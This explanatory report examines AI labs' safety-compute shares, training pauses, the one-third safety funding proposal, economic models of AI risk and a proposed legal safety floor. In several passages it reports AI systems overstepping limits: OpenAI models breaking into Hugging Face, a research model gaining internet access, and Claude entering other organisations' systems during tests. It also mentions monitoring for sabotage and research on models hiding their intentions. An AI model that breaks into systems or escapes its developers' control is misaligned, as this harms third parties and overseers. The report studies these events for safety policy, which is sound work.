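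For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on the newest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. After the break-in, it had already halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it reviewed each job before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure systems first. Even after the two weeks, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the company was "very far" from normal, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI pauses AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns*.

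A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During this pause it also delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

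A safety share would hardly reflect any of this. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 5 for safety research and 30 for a large training run. If it stops the run for two weeks for the sake of safety and leaves the chips idle, its safety share is still 5% of the total, although it has given up a great deal of capability research. The share also wouldn't reflect a decision not to release a finished model.

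A lab could also make the opposite error and count monitoring as safety research. OpenAI now has automated systems that watch its models for signs of break-ins, data theft or sabotage, and it estimates that they add about 20% to the compute used by the model runs they cover. This is 20% of a different total from the one in the 2023 promise, and the compute is used to guard models rather than to research how to make them safe. If the lab in the example monitored 40 units' worth of model runs, it would need 8 more units for the monitoring. By counting those as safety research, it could report a share of 12% instead of 5% without running any more experiments.

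Pauses are hard to check from outside as well. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some internet users suspect "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The timing is consistent with either a real safety pause or a failed run. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed by its revenue growth, which gave the company a motive to disguise a setback but also made a real delay more damaging. Anthropic said that it saw no need to slow down, so OpenAI risked falling behind a close rival. However, the break-in at Hugging Face did happen, and it would have been a good reason to stop whatever the state of the training run.

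OpenAI has since proposed a rule that doesn't depend on safety's share of compute. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would tie the pace of capability research to evidence of safety, whatever that evidence cost to produce. It would be open to the same abuse as the 2023 promise if the company that wrote the documentation were its only judge.

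## Anthropic's published safety share

Anthropic devoted about 6% of the compute it used for AI research to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. OpenAI had promised a share of its compute to safety but gave the senators no figure for what it had delivered. Anthropic published its measurement in a post on 17 September, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing. In the same post, it reported how much of its research AI performs and how closely it oversees its AI agents.

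Anthropic's published safety share is 6% of its research compute, or about 4% of its total compute. That is well below the 20% that OpenAI promised, but several times the share that promise, read literally, would have required by July 2026 if OpenAI's compute had tripled every year.

### How Anthropic sorted its compute

Anthropic called its figures conservative, Soni reports, because it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability.

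Suppose that of a lab's 100 units of research compute, 6 go mainly to safety, 84 mainly to capability and 10 equally to both. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the 10 shared units evenly would give 11%, and counting them all as safety would give 16%. Anthropic's figure is therefore more conservative the larger its shared category is. The rule also covers only projects that serve both purposes equally. If a project is two thirds safety and one third capability, counting all of it as safety would make the share too high.

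Anthropic could have reported a much higher safety share by counting model training as safety work. It still maintains in its share prospectus that safer AI requires more powerful AI, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. The rule for shared work prevents the easiest way of using that argument to raise the figure. The figure is also more believable because it is unflattering, since a company inventing a number to reassure the public would probably have picked a higher one.

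### What the 12% means

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni, Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* treat it as the safety share of AI-driven research (research that AI carries out). The Israeli business paper Globes says this most explicitly in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, reporting that about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published five weeks later, reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute.

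The first reading is almost certainly right. Ghaffary gave the two numbers as a range that depended on the type of research, which makes sense only if both are safety shares. Anthropic also described its figures as conservative, which fits this reading because counting shared work as capability lowers a safety share. It wouldn't affect how much of the research AI carries out.

Together, the two figures imply that probably less than half of Anthropic's research compute was AI-driven. If half had been, 12% of that half would account for the whole 6%, and none of the other research could have been on safety. If a quarter was AI-driven, 4% of the remaining three quarters went to safety.

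There are at least two possible reasons for the higher share in AI-driven research. Large training runs use a lot of compute for capability research, and if Anthropic doesn't count them as AI-driven, safety will make up a larger share of what remains. Safety researchers may also hand more of their work to Claude than their colleagues do. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned a more ambitious version of this, with AI doing much of the alignment research.

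### What 6% might be worth

Anthropic has not disclosed how much it spends on safety, so the dollar value of the 6% can only be roughly estimated. Tom's Hardware started with Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, which was $8.95 billion according to the company's October prospectus. It subtracted $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude, which left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that is about $356 million.

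That estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The sample week was typical of the first half of the year, although it fell two weeks after the half had ended.
- All of the $5.93 billion went on AI research, although the figure includes the company's everyday use of its own models.
- Free access to Claude cost as much as Tom's Hardware allowed for.
- Safety research used chips that cost as much as the rest. Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and if safety researchers tend to get the older ones, 6% of the chip time would be less than 6% of the money.
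- Other people would draw the line between safety and capability where Anthropic drew it.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Apart from the $5.93 billion and the 6%, the inputs are illustrations, not estimates of what happened.

| Assumption | Calculation | Safety compute in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 6% of $5.93 billion | $356 million |
| Free access cost nothing | 6% of $6.57 billion | $394 million |
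| A fifth of the $5.93 billion was not research | 6% of $4.74 billion | $285 million |
| The average week's share was 4% | 4% of $5.93 billion | $237 million |
| The average week's share was 8% | 8% of $5.93 billion | $474 million |
| A tenth of research served both ends, and half of that counts as safety | 11% of $5.93 billion | $652 million |

The choice of definition makes the biggest difference. Every row also leaves out salaries, so none is an estimate of Anthropic's total spending on safety research.

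A single week's figure can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling either. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, the compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion. If safety's share had fallen from 12% to 6% over that time, the amount spent on it would still have risen from $144 million to about $356 million. Safety researchers could have run far more experiments and still fallen further behind capability researchers. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which should eventually reveal the trend.

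### What safety competes with

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September draft of the prospectus warned of unclear returns on safety research but also predicted that the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so some of the warnings are routine. The warning about returns and the prediction could both be true if the rewards come late. Even then, a manager allocating chips this month would find it easier to justify a training run than safety research, because Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue.

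Anthropic does not seem to be short of money. Zvi, a blogger who read the full prospectus, notes that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The estimated $356 million is less than 0.3% of the total. Chips are scarcer than money, because customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply.

The prospectus allows a rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic gives up by using compute for safety research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers, or about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar of compute. At that rate, the $356 million of safety compute could have brought in about $2.4 billion. The true figure is probably lower, since additional customers may pay less than the average one. Capability research also uses compute that could serve customers,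 but it leads to new models that Anthropic can sell.

Zvi thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in its prospectus in order to sound like a normal company. Some of those costs would never appear in a figure for safety's share of compute. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy positions. Calvin's complaints included the company's heavy use of compute to speed up AI research. Amodei responded with a list of expensive choices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

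Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic gives up revenue for safety, but they don't refute Calvin's complaint about compute. The company's own figure supports that complaint, since about 94% of its research compute in the sample week went to capability research or to work that served capability and safety equally.

### Research that depends on people

According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research relies more on human expertise. For example, a researcher might spend a month working out how a model could hide its intentions from its developers and then test the idea on a small model in an afternoon, so the month's work would add very little to the compute total.

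Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that shows how much this could matter. It treats progress in AI software as the product of two inputs:

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI. Because both exponents are below one, doubling only one input less than doubles progress. Doubling compute alone multiplies progress by 2^0.45, a gain of about 37%. Doubling labour alone increases it by about 46%.

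If the formula applied equally to a lab's safety and capability teams, a safety team with 15% of the labour and 6% of the compute would produce about 10% of their combined progress. A safety team's share of the research could therefore be noticeably larger than its share of compute.

But Greenblatt's formula describes progress in AI software, and safety research may depend more on labour. If the exponents for safety were 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, doubling the safety team's compute would add only about 15% to its output. On that assumption, raising Anthropic's share from 6% to 12% would achieve little unless the company also hired more safety researchers or gave them more help from AI. Safety research may instead depend more on compute. Some of it does need a lot, since the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

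A count of safety staff would help show how much the 6% understates Anthropic's safety effort. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, by Zvi's reading of the prospectus. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff there in 2025. That would be less than 1% of the 2026 workforce, which is probably a large underestimate of the safety share.

### Checking a self-reported share

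Anthropic has a reasonable argument for publishing compute figures despite these weaknesses. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Labs need physical chips, which somebody has to buy, house and power, so an outsider can check roughly how many a lab has. The purpose of a job running on those chips is much harder to check, because the same training run could be a test of whether a model can learn to deceive or a step towards a better product.

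The choice of week could also distort the share, whether by accident or on purpose. A lab might use 6 units for safety and 94 for capability every week. If it shifts 30 of the capability units to serving customers for a week after a big training run ends, its research total falls to 70 units and its safety share rises from 6% to 8.6%, although the safety team has gained nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic picked a favourable week. Having an auditor choose the week at random, or publishing a yearly average, would remove the doubt.

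Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. The non-profit METR has already looked inside the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. A similar review of the safety share could confirm the 6% without showing readers which projects had been counted.

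In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more systematic check. A lab would log the chip-hours used by each of its computing jobs, along with details such as the chip type, model and user. It would weight the chips by type, classify the jobs as capability or other work, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that these logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would have strong reasons to exploit the loopholes. They think further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

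Their proposal is meant to track capability research, which in their example uses 66% of a lab's compute without pacing and 20% with it. An error of about six percentage points would be tolerable for detecting a change that large but would make the method useless for checking a safety share of 6%, since the true figure could be anything from almost nothing to 12%. A lab's claim to have cut capability research by two thirds would therefore be much easier to verify than a claim to have raised its safety share from 6% to 8%.

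### Figures from other labs

Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could make the same measurements. OpenAI has instead proposed that developers compare perplexity. Perplexity would help outsiders follow how fast models are improving, but it doesn't measure how much compute a lab uses for safety.

Neither Soni nor Ghaffary, who covered Anthropic's post for Reuters and Bloomberg, compared the 6% with a figure from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. They probably would have if a well-known one had existed. Outside analysts can't easily work out such figures from company accounts. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but the breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

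If other labs follow Anthropic, their figures may not be comparable at first. Business Today reports that Anthropic named the lack of standard methods as a problem.

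## The call to spend a third of research budgets on safety

Labs have so far decided for themselves what share of their resources to devote to safety. In October 2023, three months after OpenAI promised 20%, Bengio, Hinton and 23 other scientists and scholars called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

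Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of deep learning. Their co-authors included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Four worked at Chinese universities. No one in the group ran a frontier lab, but several had ties to one. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan joined it after co-writing the paper, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023.

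### What counts, and why a third

The paper lists nine kinds of work the money should pay for. Some aim to make AI safer, for example by helping people oversee systems that can produce false but convincing answers, or by explaining what happens inside a model. Others would help society manage the risks by testing for dangerous capabilities, improving risk assessment and defending against people who misuse AI.

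The list is broader than safety research as most donors define it. Reducing bias in a model would count, as would building defences against AI-assisted hacking. A company could therefore spend a third of its research budget on the listed work and still spend very little on preventing a loss of control over AI, which is one of the paper's main concerns.

Bengio and colleagues chose the figure without deriving it. They cite a 2021 research agenda on unsolved safety problems, but don't estimate what the money would achieve. Their only explanation is that a third would be "comparable to" funding for AI capabilities. That is true for a company that splits its research budget evenly between capability, safety and something else, such as product design. But if all other research is on capability, a third for safety is only half of what capability gets, and equal funding would require 50%. The figure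 makes most sense as a round number meaning several times more than now.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what it would cost a lab to spend a third of its research budget on safety. The first row of the table divides up 100 units of the compute Anthropic paid for in the first half of 2026, assuming that safety got 6% of the part used for training, research and internal purposes. The other rows show two ways of raising that share to a third.

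| | Safety | Capability, or both equally | Paying customers | Free access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 62 | 27 | 7 |
| A third, taken from capability research | 22 | 44 | 27 | 7 |
| A third, taken from paying customers | 31 | 62 | 0 | 7 |

Taking the compute from customers would end the paid service, so most of it would have to come from capability research. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and also finds that capability research is the cheaper source for a lab with accounts like Anthropic's. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Cutting capability research from 62 units to 44 would then slow it by about 16%, which would matter in a close race but is much less than a pause.

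There is no sign that any lab or government has adopted the one-third target. Gan lists the call alongside OpenAI's pledge among earlier proposals to commit resources to safety, but doesn't name anyone who adopted it. Anthropic's 6% is far below a third, although the two figures are defined differently.

### How likely is the harm, and can research reduce it?

The case for spending more rests on four claims, all of which critics have disputed: AI could cause severe harm, research can reduce that risk, companies invest too little in this research because they bear only part of the harm, and more funding would make AI safer.

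The usual evidence that AI could cause severe harm is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

These numbers are weak forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and that small changes to a question can shift the answers a great deal. They also cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that economists who study AI risk assume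 a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have.

Bengio and colleagues reply that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Their argument can hold at a probability below 5%, but only if the probability is still high enough to matter and the safety research works.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. They are hopeful mainly because so few people had tried. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, calls funding inadequate but also reports considerable uncertainty about which areas would reduce risk most for the effort. This uncertainty is a reason to spread money over many approaches, but a weaker reason to spend a lot at once, because a funder who doesn't know what works will waste more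 of a large budget than of a small one that grows with the results.

### What reducing the risk is worth

Economists have tried to put a price on the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use when they write safety rules, a figure based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

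Now suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Removing that risk is worth this much to each person:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the sum exceeds a year's income. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 to $10,000 a year each. The sum doesn't include the value of future generations, but it is an upper limit because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

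Jones's model allows for spending that only partly works. A typical person has income y, consumes c and spends x on reducing the risk. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, β discounts the future slightly, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending rises. The baseline case assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones then varies one input at a time.

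| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

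Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look far too high, even on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 a person. It reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version seems to mix units, with spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life as a multiple of one year's consumption. With both in the same unit, the best spending in the baseline case would be zero, because spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk too little to justify the cost.

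The basic calculation still works despite this problem, and it is more useful for judging the budgets of AI labs. The five biggest labs spent very roughly $30 billion to $40 billion on research compute in 2025, so a third would have been at least $10 billion. Spending an extra $10 billion a year for ten years would cost each of 340 million Americans about $300. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worth spending if it lowers the risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. Even someone who accepts the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% would only have to believe that the money could remove about a hundredth of the risk to think it worth spending.

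That is a modest requirement, though a sceptic can still doubt that research would meet it. The calculation also supports any budget of similar size, such as a quarter or a half of the labs' research spending, so it cannot show that a third is the right share.

Growiec and Prettner reach a more dramatic conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to be safe, and they call the present underinvestment "colossal". But this too is a ceiling, because they assume the payment would eliminate the risk. They also compare a share of consumption with safety's 1–3% share of AI publications, although these are shares of different totals.

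### Why companies may invest too little

A company that makes a dangerous product can lose customers, face lawsuits or go bankrupt, so it has its own reasons to spend on safety. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that some business models lead customers to demand more safety and security than others do. Customers also pay mostly for protection against failures that would hurt them, such as a data leak, and much less for protection against a disaster that would hurt everyone.

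Reducing the risk from AI can be worth far more to the public than to a lab's shareholders. Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If each life is valued at $10 million, this is worth $10,000 to each American, or $3.4 trillion in total. If the shareholders considered only their shares, they would pay at most 0.1% of $2 trillion, or $2 billion. Shareholders and managers also care about their own lives, but that adds little when the benefit is spread over hundreds of millions of people. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and Jones describes those of the AI labs as "huge".

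Competition makes this worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

In a simplified example, two labs each spend 80 units on speed and 20 on safety. Each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on speed, so each has a 50% chance. If one lab moves 30 units to safety, its chance drops to 50 out of 130, or 38%. If both do so, each is back at 50% and the race is safer. Both labs might want that outcome, but neither wants to move alone. With five labs, the first to move would drop from a 20% chance to 13.5%, a loss of about a third instead of a quarter.

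In the full model, too, adding firms speeds up development and raises the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions.

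In the model, a lab that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down as well, so a lab that voluntarily spent a third of its research budget on safety would lose less ground than it might seem. But rivals have to believe the commitment, and OpenAI's promise of 20% was too vague for anyone to check. The model also suggests that giving firms more resources can make the race safer when there are few of them, but less safe when there are many. A public subsidy for the labs' safety work could therefore backfire when many firms are competing, if it let them spend more of their own money on moving faster.

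Self-restraint is more plausible in other models. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two profit-seeking firms that can pause without government action as long as their AI is not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once it is. Even safety research that advances almost as fast as AI can does not rule out a race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of being first can cause firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

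All these results depend on how much winning is worth. Writers at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, object that AI competition has no finish line. Knowledge leaks quickly, so a leader helps its rivals catch up, and few AI products become more useful as more people use them, which makes a lead hard to keep. If they are right, labs gain less from rushing than they do in the models, but they may still rush if they *believe* the winner takes all. People also respond to what their rivals do. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after a rival had done so.

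### Would more money buy more safety?

Nobody has measured how much safety an extra dollar buys. In one of Gan's scenarios, giving up about a tenth of customer services for early safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan makes clear that these figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works. Skilled researchers are scarce, which limits how fast spending can usefully grow. Another problem is that some of the money would also make AI more capable.

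Anthropic's founders hold that safety research needs advanced models. If so, capability research is partly an investment in safety. Bengio and colleagues answer that bigger models will not solve safety problems by themselves. Some kinds of robustness improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse, and larger models are harder to interpret.

Both sides could be right, and the argument would still have little bearing on whether labs should spend a third of their research budgets on safety. A lab needs a frontier model to study one, but it doesn't need to spend 94% of its research compute on building the next. The proposal would still leave up to two thirds of the budget for capability research. The argument is stronger for a lab that falls so far behind that its safety researchers have only outdated models to study, though access to other labs' models would reduce that problem.

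### Could faster progress be safer?

A different objection draws on *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), which argues that halting progress is not safe once a risky technology is in use, and that faster progress can lower the total risk. It may bring solutions sooner, and it also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

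Suppose an existing technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year until someone invents a remedy. If the remedy takes 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If faster progress cuts that to 50 years, the total risk falls to about 4.9%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, because it comes from remaining in a dangerous state.

Transition risk comes from developing something new. If ten experiments each carry a 1% risk, the total is about 9.6% whether they take ten years or twenty. If haste raises the risk of each experiment to 2%, the total is about 18%. According to a passage from the latest version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth can increase transition risk in this way, so the safest rate of growth may have an upper limit, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

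The 2024 version of the theory, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, is about "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technology speeds up together, safety included. It doesn't go as far as the newsletter Faster, please!, which presented the theory as a case for speeding up AI and, in the headline of *AI acceleration*, called acceleration "the solution to AI risk". Moving money from capability to safety changes the direction of progress, and the theory gives no reason to oppose that. Under the theory, the move could still do harm, because if less capability research delays a cure or a defence against pandemics, people spend longer exposed to the dangers those would remove.

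Wealth may not bring safety when countries are racing each other. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, one reader objected that fear of losing to a rival can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Another raised an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that extra people and computing power help unsafe AI more than safe AI, which would mean that general economic growth favors unsafe AI.

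### Resilience and present harms

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, as electricity did. They put more weight on making society resilient to accidents and misuse. On this view, money for stronger email filters and better-protected hospitals may do more good than money for aligning a superintelligence that might never exist.

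The disagreement is partly about proportions, since the one-third proposal also includes resilience. But Bengio and colleagues think that sufficiently capable AI will eventually get around defences built by people, and that resilience therefore depends on alignment in the long run. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 supports both positions in part. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the models had also escaped their developer's control, and a budget spent only on hospitals and email filters would not have addressed that cause.

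Other critics say the neglected harms are those happening now. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise AI safety for putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different groups. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in summer 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. When researchers chose from a list of possible harms, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that the British public chose in an earlier survey.

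*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) calls the choice between present and future harms a false one, because work on safe AI can help with both. Some research does, such as methods for making a model honest, but budgets still involve some choice between the two. A researcher who spends the year on biased credit scores isn't spending it on models that deceive their developers. The one-third proposal doesn't specify how to divide the money between present and future harms. That vagueness probably helped 25 people with different worries agree on a number, but it would let a company choose whichever work was cheapest or most useful for its products.

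### What AI researchers want

Most AI researchers want safety research to get more attention. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it does now, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Another team asked a similar question in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

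| Year of survey | Sample | Want more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2019 | 524 in the whole survey | 68% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

In 2023, half of the respondents saw bias listed as an example of safety research, and their answers hardly differed from the other half's. So the majority doesn't seem to depend on whether people have present harms in mind.

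The support is widespread but weak. Respondents weren't asked about money, let alone about spending a third of research budgets on safety. In 2023, more than half said that AI doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. They also disagreed about the pace of progress over the next five years, with 35% preferring slower progress, 39% faster, and 27% the current speed.

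O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Their own survey also has weaknesses. About 4% of the people they invited were in the final sample, compared with 15% who took part in the 2023 survey. They also counted "alignment and control", which drew another 4% of answers, separately from existential risk. Together, the two categories may have been about as common as worries about jobs.

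The two surveys' findings are compatible, because someone can worry most about misinformation, see a 5% chance of catastrophe and want more safety research for both reasons. Both surveys predate OpenAI's pauses and the break-in at Hugging Face, so they may no longer reflect what researchers think.

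## A legal minimum for safety compute

OpenAI's promise was too vague to check, and no lab is known to have accepted the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety. A government could instead set a safety floor, a minimum share of compute that each lab must devote to safety research. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed one in August 2026. It was responding to a letter in which lab employees had asked the US government for a way to slow down.

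### The letter and the essay

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including some senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days later Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond what people could understand or control, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

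OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that month. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in the week of the letter, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examines the reasoning behind it. According to Fist and Khan, the signers assumed that labs are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down would help. Fist and Khan considered these assumptions uncertain but likely enough to justify cheap preparations. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Transformer quotes, questioned whether the labs were as helpless as they implied, arguing that any leading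 lab can already slow its rivals by slowing itself. That fits the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a credible commitment to safety by one lab leads the others to ease off.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs had to slow their gains in capability so that prevention could keep up. He said they should then "make wise use of the time", which Gan reads as an argument for spending it on safety research.

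The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes Amodei's three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier lab. Labs in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, under an antitrust waiver. Governments would then seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly ending in a full pause.

None of these steps sets a safety share, but slowing down would help safety research even if the share stayed the same. If a lab releases a new model every twelve months instead of every six, a safety team of the same size has twice as long to study each one. A safety floor instead gives the team more compute in the time it has.

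Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei within hours, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon joined them, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia advised developers to run as fast as they could, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). President Trump called the fears a hoax, said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

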